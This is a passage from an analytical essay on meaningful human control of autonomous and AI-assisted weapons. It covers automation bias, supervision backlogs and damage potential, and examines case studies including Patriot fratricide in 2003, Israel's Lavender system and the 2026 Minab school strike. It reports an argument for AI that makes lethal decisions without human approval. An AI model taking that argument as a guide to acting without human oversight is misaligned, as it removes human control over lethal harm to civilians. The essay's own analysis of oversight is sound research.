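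Ayeza Areej recommends clear limits on where adaptive systems may operate, continuous monitoring, and reliable ways to switch them off. None of the recent incidents she cites involved a weapon that was learning in battle, so the danger is in the future.

A force could remove much of this problem by allowing the weapon to learn only at base. The weapon would collect data on each mission, engineers would retrain it, and testers would check the new version before launch. But an enemy who changed camouflage every few days would then stay ahead of the weapon. Whether the weapon learned at base or in the field, limits on area, time and number of attacks would help if engineers kept them outside the part that learns. For example, a weapon limited to two attacks could not make a third, even if it had learned to misidentify lorries.

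### What a supervisor needs

Where limits set in advance leave gaps, a person has to supervise the weapon. The supervisor needs time, information, the authority to stop the weapon and a working link to it. Jamming can cut the link, but supervision can also fail when the link works perfectly.

Missile defence leaves people the least time to intervene. According to Cummings, even a fully attentive person takes about half a second to see a problem and act. Suddenly handing control back to a person is also dangerous. Van Diggelen and colleagues argue that if a self-driving car does this during a motorway emergency, the driver was never really in control and will be blamed for a design fault.

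Elke Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, explains that operators can intervene sensibly only if what they see matches a mental model they have built through experience. A learned system may not match that model, because it may rely on features that no person would think of. One network trained to tell wolves from dogs relied on the background, since the wolves in its training pictures often stood on snow. An operator who assumed that it relied on the animal's appearance would not know when to doubt its answers. Frequent software updates make the problem worse by changing the system that the operator has just learned to understand.

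A confidence score may not help. Devitt describes a sensor that reports with 95% confidence that it has found an enemy truck, when the enemy has only set out cardboard wheels to fool it. She also points out that formal authority is of little use to people who feel out of their depth. They may avoid intervening even when things are going badly, because they fear being blamed.

Automation bias further weakens supervision. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, defines it as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when evidence contradicts it. Feldman and colleagues say the bias grows as users trust the system a little more each time it gets something right, until they turn their attention elsewhere. The researchers cite this trust as one factor in the Patriot missile system's attacks on friendly forces in Iraq.

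Suppose a system recommends 1,000 attacks, of which 50 are mistaken. A supervisor who examines every recommendation and catches 90% of the mistakes lets 5 through. If the same supervisor examines only one recommendation in five and approves the rest on trust, 41 mistakes get through. The force could still truthfully report that a person had approved every attack. The supervisor's habit is understandable, since 95% of the recommendations were correct and most checks would have found no mistake.

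Kahn argues that armed forces can manage automation bias through testing, training and doctrine, but she does not conclude that people should check everything. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep both hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because the flight computer does the job better and manual correction makes a crash more likely. Her argument is convincing for a catapult launch, which has the same purpose every time. But whether a bridge is still worth destroying can change from one hour to the next, and training people to leave the machine alone would remove the only part of the system that can judge whether it is.

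### The backlog

Hill and Gerras (2024), professors at the US Army War College, think that no amount of training will keep human approval effective in a fast war. They compare the approving officer to a woman in an old television comedy who wraps chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, she hides chocolates in her clothes, and the supervisor, pleased with the result, orders the belt to run faster.

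Suppose software recommends 30 targets an hour and an officer needs three minutes to review each one. The officer can review 20 an hour, so after six hours 60 targets are waiting and a new one will wait three hours for review. By then the target may have moved. American forces claimed to have hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 Iran campaign, an average of over 40 an hour.

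Hill and Gerras expect officers to improvise, perhaps by bundling recommendations, deferring to the software, or changing its settings without permission so that it handles more cases by itself. Bundling clears the backlog in the example, but an officer who approves ten targets in three minutes spends an average of 18 seconds on each. One user of Israel's Lavender system reported spending 20 seconds per target and having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

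Supervision may also suffer even when supervisors have plenty of time. Hill and Gerras cite research by Shane Schweitzer and others in which people rated job applicants as less human when they believed an algorithm had selected them. If supervisors see targets selected by software in the same way, the software would weaken the moral judgement that they are there to provide.

In the last essay of the series, Hill and Gerras argue that the United States should develop AI that makes lethal decisions by itself, rather than slow the machines down, and should judge it by whether it outperforms human experts in rigorous tests. They quote Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, who said, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose."

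Their forecast rests on psychology and analogy, not on an experiment with officers and targeting software. It also assumes that nobody can slow the rate at which targets arrive. That is true for a ship under missile attack, but the purpose there is obvious and unlikely to change within the next minute, so packages prepared in advance work well. An attacker with a list of warehouses and bridges can usually choose how many to strike in an hour. If it hurries through the list, it is choosing to give up supervision where knowledge of the purpose matters most.

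### How much damage before anyone can stop it?

No supervisor prevents every mistake, so the harm a mistake could do also matters. Scharre counts any behaviour that departs from the operator's intentions as a loss of effective control. To keep control, the operator must be able to predict what the system will do, including when it will fail, and correct it when it does. Scharre defines a system's "damage potential" as the harm it could do before a person corrects a failure. This depends on the type of weapon and target, how fast the system attacks, its ammunition, its reach, and how long people need to step in.

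Suppose a weapon starts to attack the wrong targets, one every ten minutes, and people need thirty minutes from the first wrong attack to notice and stop it. It attacks at the start, after ten minutes and after twenty, which makes three wrong attacks. Other arrangements give very different results:

| Arrangement | Time to regain control | Most wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One weapon with 12 missiles, a person checks the result before approving the next attack | Before the second attack | 1 |
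| One weapon with 12 missiles, supervised | 30 minutes | 3 |
| One weapon with 12 missiles, no link | Never | 12 |
| 100 single-use munitions released together | 30 minutes | Up to 100 |

The supervisors in the last row are as quick as those in the second, but all the munitions may have struck before anyone reacts. Scharre calls such supervision an illusion of control, and compares it to giving an inattentive passenger the chance to grab the wheel of a self-driving car at motorway speed.

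Identical software adds a further danger because one flaw can make many weapons fail at once. Human crews make many mistakes too, but a hundred crews rarely make the same one at the same time. If each of the 100 munitions has a separate 1% chance of attacking a wrong target, the force should expect one wrong attack, and the chance that all 100 go wrong is practically nil. If instead there is a 1% chance that all 100 meet a situation that triggers the same flaw, the expected number is still one, but there is a 1% chance of 100 wrong attacks. An average error rate from a test would not distinguish the two cases. This is why Scharre asks forces to add up the damage potential of all weapons of the same type in use at once.

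Commanders can apply Scharre's measure by releasing the munitions in groups of ten and checking the results before releasing more, which cuts the worst case to ten if they stop after the first group. This does not require the weapon to understand anything. But damage potential is only an upper limit on harm, and a single wrong attack can still hit a hospital.

### Tracking and tracing

Scharre deliberately leaves aside what would make control morally adequate. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to answer that question in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They build on a theory of free will in which people are responsible for what they do if they act from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. They derive two conditions from this theory, called tracking and tracing.

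Tracking requires the system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", a phrase from their paper quoted in *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me*, an interview study with doctors. Tracing requires someone who designed or uses the system to have a proper moral understanding of what it does. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that tracking is a matter of degree. It depends on whether the machine's behaviour changes when the relevant reasons change, and doesn't require anyone to steer the machine directly.

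One test of this is to imagine four changes after a weapon is sent to destroy a radar so that a raid can pass: headquarters cancels the raid, the two sides agree a ceasefire, an ambulance with a red cross stops beside the radar, or a family takes shelter in an unmarked hut next to it. A narrow weapon with software that recognises red crosses would respond to the ambulance and carry on in the other three cases. On its own, the weapon tracks a few reasons that have a visible sign and none that depend on the plan.

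The answer changes if "the system" includes people. If headquarters can reach the weapon and somebody there remembers why it was sent, the cancelled raid and the ceasefire will lead to an abort order, so the weapon and its staff together respond to three of the four changes. If someone is also watching clear video from the weapon, they may respond to the family as well. A narrow weapon can therefore be part of a system that meets the tracking condition quite well, but when the link fails, the weapon responds to only one of the four changes. Even with a working link, *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) notes that involving someone does not make them effective, particularly if the system is much faster than they are.

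Tracking also does not specify whose reasons the weapon should respond to. A commander may want the radar destroyed almost regardless of the consequences, while the force's lawyer thinks the family's presence makes the attack illegal. A weapon that responded perfectly to the commander's reasons would fail to respond to the lawyer's, so somebody has to rank those reasons before anyone can test for tracking.

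Tracing is easier for narrow weapons. The engineers who built the wartime homing torpedo knew exactly how it steered, and the aircrews knew what it would attack. Schwarz doubts that people can understand weapons that use modern AI in this way. She starts from the same theory of responsibility as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven but is much more pessimistic. She argues that people are responsible only if they know enough to foresee the result and the decision is really theirs. Opaque software undermines their knowledge, and a screen that shows a few options under time pressure shapes their decision. She accepts that "meaningful human control" is useful as a legal safeguard, but she fears that people who rarely make such decisions for themselves will lose the ability to make them.

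Her doubts apply much less to a torpedo that homes on sound than to software that ranks thousands of people by methods its users cannot follow. This makes it hard for a commander to satisfy both conditions together. Software that could connect a cancelled raid with the radar would let the weapon respond to more reasons without a link, but fewer people could explain how it made the connection.

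## What does the record of systems in use show?

The Patriot, the air-defence system that American forces took to Iraq in 2003, met most of the conditions that defenders of narrow weapons set. Its main purpose, shooting down ballistic missiles, was obvious and unlikely to change. Programmers had fixed its target profiles beforehand, and a crew could decide whether to fire. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Other sensors confirmed eight interceptions, the ninth probably succeeded too, and none of the missiles hurt anyone. But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

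### Two aircraft that looked like missiles

On 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains why a Patriot battery fired at it. The battery's software sorted objects by their flight path and other features, including whether they answered an electronic identification signal. The software's profile for anti-radiation missiles, which home on radars, was very broad because programmers had based it on the many types available worldwide. The Tornado matched that profile as it began its descent. It also failed to answer the signal, most likely because its transponder had lost power without warning in the cockpit.

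The crew's screen wrongly showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, and they had about a minute to decide. They fired, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed both airmen. The British inquiry believed that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the army had trained them to fire early and trust the system, not to spot false alarms. They also lacked a full picture of the airspace because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. FlightGlobal reports that the battery had hit an Iraqi missile the day before and was monitoring up to 50 tracks.

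The other aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18. A Patriot missile killed its pilot, whom The Register (2004) names as Nathan White, as he was flying back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The system had classified this aircraft as a ballistic missile. Less is publicly known about why, because the Defense Science Board's full report is secret. Its unclassified summary warns that investigators often had too little data to establish the exact causes of such incidents.

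Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the war, so Patriots shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 flights. That rate is low, but there were also few real targets. If the software had recognised every missile and correctly classified 99.98% of the flights, it would still have raised about eight false alarms alongside nine real ones. A crew that trusted every alarm would have been wrong nearly half the time.

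Telling the software the battery's purpose would not have saved the Tornado. The crew already knew they were there to protect ground troops, and shooting down a real anti-radiation missile would have served that purpose. They needed to know that the object was an aircraft. The inquiry thought the profile should have covered only the missiles that Iraq was known to have, and a programmer could have entered that information before the war.

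The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more control, though it accepted that the system would still need its largely automatic design against heavy missile attacks. Extra control only helps if operators have the skills to use it, and an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) found that Patriot officers had lost some of their skills for keeping track of aircraft because their training had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years.

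Iran's opening strikes on American bases in 2026 were much heavier. An Army report cited in CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike after criticism* describes them as the most intense sustained air attack on US forces since the Second World War. American and allied forces intercepted most of them. The published passages do not specify how many interceptions a person approved, so they are better evidence for air defence in general than for autonomy. On 1 March, the defenders again lacked information they needed, and a drone that nobody detected killed six American soldiers in Kuwait.

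Ukraine has gone further with Octopus, an interceptor drone designed to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each attack. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that waiting for approval during a mass attack could cost more lives than letting the interceptor act under rules set in advance. This is plausible because an incoming attack drone is nearly always worth destroying, but the piece gives no figures for how often Octopus hits the wrong target.

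### Lavender and Gospel

Lavender and Gospel, Israel's targeting systems in Gaza, suggest men and buildings to attack, and people make the final decision. Hammond's *Use of AI in War* argues that in practice those people did little more than rubber-stamp the suggestions.

One Lavender user reported a pace of 20 seconds per target, which would let an officer approve 180 names an hour. Hehir likewise writes that operators in Gaza took "mere seconds" to verify and approve a strike.

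The Israeli army disputes such accounts. In April 2024, after the first press reports about Lavender, it denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

Some of this disagreement may be about words. Software that cross-checks intelligence about a man can also give him a score, and an army can require independent examinations that its officers then rush. Logs of how long each review took would help settle the matter, but none are public. One user's testimony, if accurate, shows that very short reviews happened, but not how common they were.

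If the users are right, the main fault was poor supervision. A lack of facts probably contributed, since surveillance data can link a man to a militant group without showing what he did for it. A lack of understanding of the mission's purpose could matter more for Gospel, because a building's military value depends on the army's plan. To show that it did, an investigator would need to link a particular strike to the recommendation behind it and to the army's aim that day. The public accounts of Gospel do not do this.

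### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths in war, counted at least 157 people killed, most of them children. Iranian state media gave a total of 182.

The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* summarises the fullest account of the causes, a Bloomberg investigation based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former US officials. The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. By about 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the military area. Commercial satellite images from the following year showed a football pitch and brightly painted buildings.

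An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Seven years later, that database still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guards facility. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that analysts looked at the building again in later years but did not correct the entry.

Before the attack, staff processed the site through Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 sources of data. The site came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed it. Such a review was not required, and officials told Bloomberg that cuts had reduced the team responsible at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, from ten people to one.

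AI therefore seems to have played a part, though its extent is disputed. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported in March that its sources blamed people. Bloomberg's sources later said that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven because they expected it to catch outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir answered that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

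These accounts are compatible. Zee News reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself, but software that works properly can still contribute to a mistake if people skip a check they assume it performs. The Decoder notes earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude was running inside Maven and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but those reports do not establish that Claude suggested the school.

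Senior commanders bypassed warnings in the databases that the intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date, according to Zachary Cohen's CNN report *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. His sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's own software for developing targets. If so, this is hard to reconcile with the account that other people were waiting for the software to warn them. Possibly the alerts showed only that an entry was old, and staff expected Maven to find out what was wrong with it.

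Minab resembles the version of Maoz's munitions example in which the hospital is missing from the data. A system that fully understood why the United States wanted to destroy a naval base would have recommended the same strike, because its database listed a naval base there. Software can check a seven-year-old entry without grasping how terrible it would be to hit a school, although a critic could reasonably argue that anyone who did grasp this would have checked. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* cites a person familiar with the matter as saying the function had already found some.

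All this comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to shift blame from commanders to a contractor or the reverse. The Pentagon has published no findings. In October, The Straits Times (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*) carried a Bloomberg report that officials wanted to wait until after the elections to publish the report, although the inquiry had been almost complete for months. On 22 November, 72news.ru (2026), relaying an article in *The Atlantic*, reported that there was still no official explanation.

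Without waiting for the Pentagon's judgment, a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission also found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The second finding concerns the duty of precaution, which applies whatever software the planners used.

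### A thousand targets in a day

At US Central Command's claimed pace of more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, one reviewer checking every target would have about 86 seconds for each, while twenty reviewers dividing the targets among them would have about 29 minutes for each. These staffing levels are assumptions, since the Pentagon has not disclosed how many people checked targets. Hehir writes that the United States reportedly aims for 1,000 strikes in an hour, which would leave far less time.

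| Assumed number of reviewers | Time per target, 1,000 in a day | Time per target, 1,000 in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 3.6 seconds |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 72 seconds |
| 200 | 4.8 hours | 12 minutes |

Planners had prepared many of the targets before the war and did not have to fit every review into the day of the strikes, so the middle column does not show how long anyone spent on the school. But the preparation was also fast. Checking a list of proposed targets could take hours in earlier conflicts, and people familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that Maven had condensed much of this work into minutes.

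An analyst with 29 minutes could probably have compared the database entry for Minab with a recent satellite picture and noticed a football pitch. Finding a 2019 note in an unconnected system might have taken longer. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit planned targets is different from responding to an emergency. The United States chose when to start this war, so it could have taken another week to check its target list.

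High volume also means that even a low error rate produces repeated errors. According to 72news.ru, the Pentagon reported that 13,000 targets were struck in the first weeks. If one database entry in 1,000 were as wrong as the one for Minab, there would have been 13 such strikes.

Ukraine has a similar problem with far more targets. The Cipher Brief describes Avengers, software that can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or about one every 50 seconds, in video from drones and cameras. People still validate the targets and decide which are worth a munition. Deciding which to attack depends on the mission's purpose. A tank that Avengers identifies correctly may not be worth attacking if the brigade needs its last drones elsewhere.

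### Drones without an operator

Autonomy in Ukraine is typically limited to the last stretch of a drone's flight. A pilot steers the drone toward a vehicle and selects it on a screen, and software keeps the drone on course if jamming cuts the link. That makes it a homing munition, not an autonomous weapon. If the link fails 500 metres away and the drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour, nobody can stop it for the last 18 seconds. An ambulance could pull up beside the vehicle in that time, but the commander's plan is very unlikely to change.

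Letting the software choose targets would be a much bigger step. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets, because the rest are camouflaged. The same article cites Pentagon data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time. The Pentagon figures date from 2024 or before, and image recognition has improved since.

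Homeland Security Newswire relays a report of 10 June 2026 that Ukrainian forces used ten "Terminator" drones to find and attack targets with no human in the loop. According to the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the drones had no communications link and relied on their onboard AI. They reportedly killed Russian soldiers.

Even if this is true, the drones did what their users wanted. A commander who sends out drones knowing that they will attack without a link has accepted in advance that they may do so without further approval. The claim depends on the word of one developer, who has an interest in making the product sound capable. The claim also omits the most useful details, such as how large an area the drones searched, what target profile they used, and whether they attacked anything else.

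The other case is a Russian drone that killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. The wreck contained cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna for receiving an operator's commands. Ukrainian air-defence commanders concluded that the drone had guided itself the whole way.

If the drone really had no antenna, that is strong evidence that nobody was steering it, but much weaker evidence that it chose its own target. A drone can also use a chip and cameras to navigate to coordinates chosen by a person, by comparing the ground below with stored images. Even if the drone did select its target, the deaths may have occurred because its software mistook civilians for soldiers, or because the people who launched it meant it to hit civilians, in which case they did not lose control of it. Investigators would need to recover the target profile or the stored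 route from the chip to distinguish these possibilities.

### A capsized tug

A US Navy drone boat capsized a tug after three minutes out of control, in a test that involved no target. The Coast Guard rescued the tug's captain. Hehir, who works for a group that campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, describes the incident in one sentence and does not give a cause. The fault may have been in the software, the radio link or the way the crew set up the test.

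A malfunction seems the most likely explanation. A boat can stop on command without understanding what a test is for, and a reliable cut-off switch would have helped more than such understanding. The incident does show how quickly a failure can cause harm. A supervisor who first had to notice the problem would do well to respond within three minutes, but that was too slow for the tug's crew.

### Causes compared

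The cases sort roughly as follows:

| Case | Likeliest cause on the public evidence | Did missing purpose cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Missing facts and poor supervision | No |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Missing facts, details secret | Probably not |
| Lavender and Gospel | Poor supervision, which the army disputes | Unknown |
| Minab, 2026 | Missing facts and poor supervision | Probably not |
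| Ten Ukrainian drones, 2026 | No known failure | No sign of it |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Unknown, possibly a deliberate attack | Unknown |
| Navy drone boat | Probably a malfunction | No |

Nobody can show from public evidence that any of these seven cases happened because a system did not understand the purpose of its mission. This supports the view that the real problems are bad data and weak supervision, which armies can fix without building machines that understand their missions. It is weaker support for narrow weapons themselves, because supervision failed in several cases for the reasons critics give, such as lack of time and too much trust in the software.

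The absence of purpose from the list has two possible explanations. Failures of this kind may be rare, because armies have mostly used autonomy where the purpose of an attack is stable, as in missile defence, or for the last few seconds of a weapon's flight. They may also be hard to see. Someone finds the wreck when a Patriot destroys a friendly aircraft, but if a weapon destroys a bridge that stopped mattering six hours earlier, the video shows a direct hit on the assigned target and the force will probably count it as a success.

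To find such failures, somebody has to compare the strike with the plan at the moment of impact. The American military comes close to this with a standard three-stage review after a notable strike, which Cohen describes. The first two stages cover questions such as whether the weapon hit and damaged its intended target. In the third, analysts look at all the intelligence and assess how the strike affected the wider mission. For Minab, the military finished the first two stages within a week but had still not ordered the third in early July. A US official told CNN that the separate inquiry was meant to replace the third stage.

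Some evidence may not exist. Finding out whether AI contributed to a particular death depends on someone having recorded what the software recommended and how people responded to it. Hehir reports that when asked about civilian deaths from reportedly AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been used.

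## How much general reasoning do battlefield systems need?

Armies have mostly used autonomy where the purpose of an attack is unlikely to change before impact, but some officers now want drones that understand what a commander is trying to achieve. In October 2025, Brigadier General Travis McIntosh of the US 101st Airborne Division told a conference that AI autonomy would start to help his troops once drones "can understand commander's intent". Defense One's *The Army wants drones that understand ‘commander’s intent’* (2025) explains that a drone ambush takes four soldiers: one to fly, one to stand guard, one to carry the equipment and one to set up the antennas. McIntosh wants soldiers to give drones orders instead of piloting them.

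Major General Clair Gill, the Army's senior aviator, described a more modest arrangement on the same panel. He said that soldiers can already use a large language model to tell a drone what to do, and that algorithms then carry out the instructions "in a very disciplined fashion".

Suppose a platoon leader says, "Keep that road closed until our convoy has passed." In Gill's arrangement, the language model might turn this into a search area, a time limit and a target profile, and narrow software on the drone would act on them. If the convoy passes early, that software has no information linking the convoy to the road closure. Someone then has to call the drone off, unless it carries software that can still use the original order after launch.

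### From reflexes to judgement

Missy Cummings, who favours certifying weapons over controlling them at the moment of firing, uses a four-level scale to compare how much reasoning different jobs need. The scale, from her chapter in Chatham House's *Disruption Anticipated* (2018), extends a classification of human behaviour by the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen.

Skill-based behaviour is a fast reaction to a signal, as when a pilot keeps an aircraft level. An autopilot does this with equations that compare where the aircraft is with where it should be. Rule-based behaviour follows a stored procedure. When a fire warning lights up, a pilot steadies the aircraft and then looks up the steps in a manual. Knowledge-based behaviour starts when no procedure fits and someone has to imagine how different actions would turn out. Cummings gives the example of the airliner that landed on the Hudson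 River in 2009, whose captain had to choose between ditching and trying to reach an airport. Expert behaviour is the highest level, in which judgement and intuition let a person choose well without comparing every option.

Uncertainty increases the amount of reasoning a task requires, because a rule only helps if the system can tell which rule applies. A drone and a driverless car both have the simple goal of following a route to a destination, but the car's task is harder. The sky is fairly empty, so the drone can manage with a map of obstacles and no-fly zones, a satellite position and a radar. The car has to predict what every nearby driver, cyclist and pedestrian will do in the next few seconds, and its sensors are less reliable.

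Many countries have missiles that can hit a fixed target on a military base, but Cummings wrote that no drone could yet find a particular person in live video and confirm that firing would kill nobody else.

Her view of what machines can do is out of date, partly because simulators can turn some expert tasks into skills. Air combat requires quick judgement against an opponent who is trying to surprise the pilot. Yet *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which software from the German company Helsing flew a Gripen fighter, with a person aboard to supervise, against a piloted Gripen. Helsing claims that the software can gain decades of virtual combat experience in 24 hours. This kind of training is possible because the goal of a dogfight stays the same and a simulator can score the result.

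A task's position on the ladder also depends little on its purpose. Destroying the bridge in the earlier example would be near the bottom, because the bridge has fixed coordinates and looks like nothing else nearby. But whether to destroy it depends on an armoured column's route. A planner therefore has to consider both how confusing the scene will be and how likely the reason for the attack is to change before impact.

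### Small models with one job each

Defenders of narrow systems would limit how much general reasoning weapons do. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), a guide for commanders, took this position and called for more automation instead of autonomy. In its example, an aircraft searches an area for one type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. The Ministry doubted that commanders or politicians would want machines that chose their own course of action, since this would limit what the commanders and politicians could decide.

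Narrow tasks are also easier to perform and test. Cummings cites an early image-recognition program that identified objects correctly 15.8% of the time from 22,000 categories. Other programs were right 60–70% of the time with 1,000 categories. The comparison is rough because the programs differed, and current ones are far better. But with fewer possible answers, software has fewer ways to go wrong, and testers can check a larger share of them.

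A system with a narrow job can still use a large model. The Pentagon's GAMECHANGER tool uses a large language model to search defence policies and find conflicts between them. Wood and colleagues think it avoids many of the usual problems with such models because it mainly retrieves documents and writes little itself.

The critic of Maoz who wanted to treat AI failures as engineering faults would divide targeting among several specialised models. One would estimate civilian harm, and testers would measure how often it failed to count people who were there. Another would check the age of the data and flag any target whose records predated its last confirmed status. A third would compare the proposed strike with a structured version of the rules of engagement. If the harm estimates were poor, engineers would know which model to repair, but they would learn much less from one large model that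 processed all the data and returned "approve".

The check on the data's age would probably have flagged the seven-year-old entry for the school in Minab. But commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence, so the check would also have needed some power to delay the strike.

Good scores for each model don't guarantee a good combined result. If each of the three handles 99% of cases correctly and their errors are independent, all three are right in about 97% of cases, so about 30 of every 1,000 targets would involve at least one error. Testers can at least predict this figure from the separate scores.

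Errors that arise between the models are harder to predict. For example, the data check might mark a building "confirmed" because a satellite photograph from last week shows it still standing, while the legal check treats "confirmed" as meaning that soldiers still use it. Both models could have passed their own tests. A language model summarising the file between the two checks could introduce a similar mistake. Wood and colleagues warn that such models may replace a legal term with one that sounds similar but has a different legal meaning.

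Testers can look for these errors by running the whole pipeline, but that takes more work. If each of three models has to handle ten kinds of situation, testing them separately takes 30 cases, while testing every combination takes 1,000. Splitting up the system makes faults easier to locate, but testers still have to test the parts together.

The other difficulty is that no model in the pipeline has information about the purpose of the strike. One counts people, one compares dates and one applies rules, so somebody has to enter the strike's expected military advantage into the legal check. That figure goes out of date when the plan changes, as it did for the bridge when the enemy rerouted the column.

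Engineers could add a model that stores the reason for each target and flags when that reason no longer holds. For the bridge, staff might enter "the column needs this crossing". Ordinary software could then compare that with reports of the column's route. But staff have to think of the right condition. If the defenders abandon the town at midnight, the column may still need the crossing, so the software would raise no flag even though the bridge no longer matters to the defence. The pipeline therefore still needs a person who knows the plan, although it can make that person's work much easier.

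### Britain's high bar

Others hold that a machine working by itself needs broad understanding. In the 2017 guide, which Boulanin quotes, Britain officially defined an autonomous system as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Such a system uses this understanding and what it perceives to choose a course of action that brings about the desired result, and it can do so without human oversight. The UK Ministry of Defence expected the system's overall activity to be predictable even if its individual actions were not.

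The Ministry classed anything that followed preset rules as "automated", whatever the manufacturer called it. This included the Phalanx gun, which can detect and fire at incoming missiles by itself. The guide stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. It also stated that such weapons did not exist and might never exist.

Critics objected that this promise placed no real limits on Britain. According to Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018), the government could appear restrained while remaining free to build weapons with more and more autonomy. For example, a weapon that searched a wide area and attacked any radar it found would not count as autonomous if it followed preset rules throughout. A House of Lords committee called the government's definition "clearly out of step" with those of other countries, as Article 36's *Lords AI committee*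 reported. The government replied that the United Nations expert group had not agreed on a definition, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Ministry of Defence*.

The Ministry later withdrew the guide. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to Parliament in April 2023, Watts recommended a definition closer to the American one, which also covers simple weapons. He considered the British standard very high and possibly unattainable.

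In 2018, Major Kathleen McKendrick, a British Army officer, defended the definition in the World Economic Forum's *Banning autonomous weapons is not the answer*. She described it as the minimum standard a machine would have to meet before anyone could consider handing it responsibility, and she doubted that any machine would meet it.

The two sides wanted to use the definition for different purposes. It is a poor way to decide which weapons to regulate, because it leaves out all the autonomous weapons that armies have used. It is more plausible as a condition for leaving a machine unsupervised, but it is too demanding for some jobs. For example, a gun that fires at incoming missiles for a few seconds can work without understanding anyone's intent.

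McKendrick's standard makes most sense for situations that nobody foresaw. If any fact might affect a legal judgement, as Schieman argues, a programmer cannot list every case in advance. The Hudson landing shows why someone might then need to reason beyond the rules. But the captain had to land somewhere, while a weapon in an unclear situation can often hold fire and return to base. That response needs only a simple rule, which works well when letting a target go does little harm.

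Holding fire by default works badly when people would die as a result. Against an incoming missile, a simple rule in favour of firing may be good enough. In the earlier case of the tank that shells a hospital from beside an occupied house, neither "always fire" nor "always hold fire" is acceptable. A weapon that encountered this tank with no link to a person would need something like the understanding in the British definition. General-purpose models have made that standard seem more attainable, but experiments are needed to show whether they keep to a mission's purpose.

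### Different jobs, different needs

The Ministry moved toward a third position in 2018. Article 36 notes that an annex to a new concept paper suggested autonomy was more useful as a relative term, describing how far a system could accomplish a particular task. On this view, how much reasoning a system needs depends on its task.

Wood and colleagues develop a similar idea in detail. They want people to stop debating "AI" in general, because an objection to one system may not apply to another. For example, decision-support systems may lead people to hand over judgements they should make themselves. This is a greater concern when the software recommends whom to kill than when it translates intercepted calls.

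Wood and colleagues use the term "last mile" autonomy for systems that handle the final part of an attack. These include software that keeps a drone on course after its link fails and weapons that pick targets within tight limits, such as the American LRASM missile, which can select a particular ship from a group. They think the main concern with such systems is reliability. For instance, they question the South Korean Cheongeom anti-tank missile because its developers trained it on just over 800,000 images, equivalent to 3.7 to 9.25 hours of video. Playing time is a weak measure of training data, since 800,000 varied pictures could teach a program more than a month of film of the same field would. But they are right that a large number of images does not by itself show that a weapon is reliable.

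They also place the Harpy in this group, but it fits less well. It searches for hours, so the reason for its attack may no longer hold by the time it strikes, however reliably it recognises radars.

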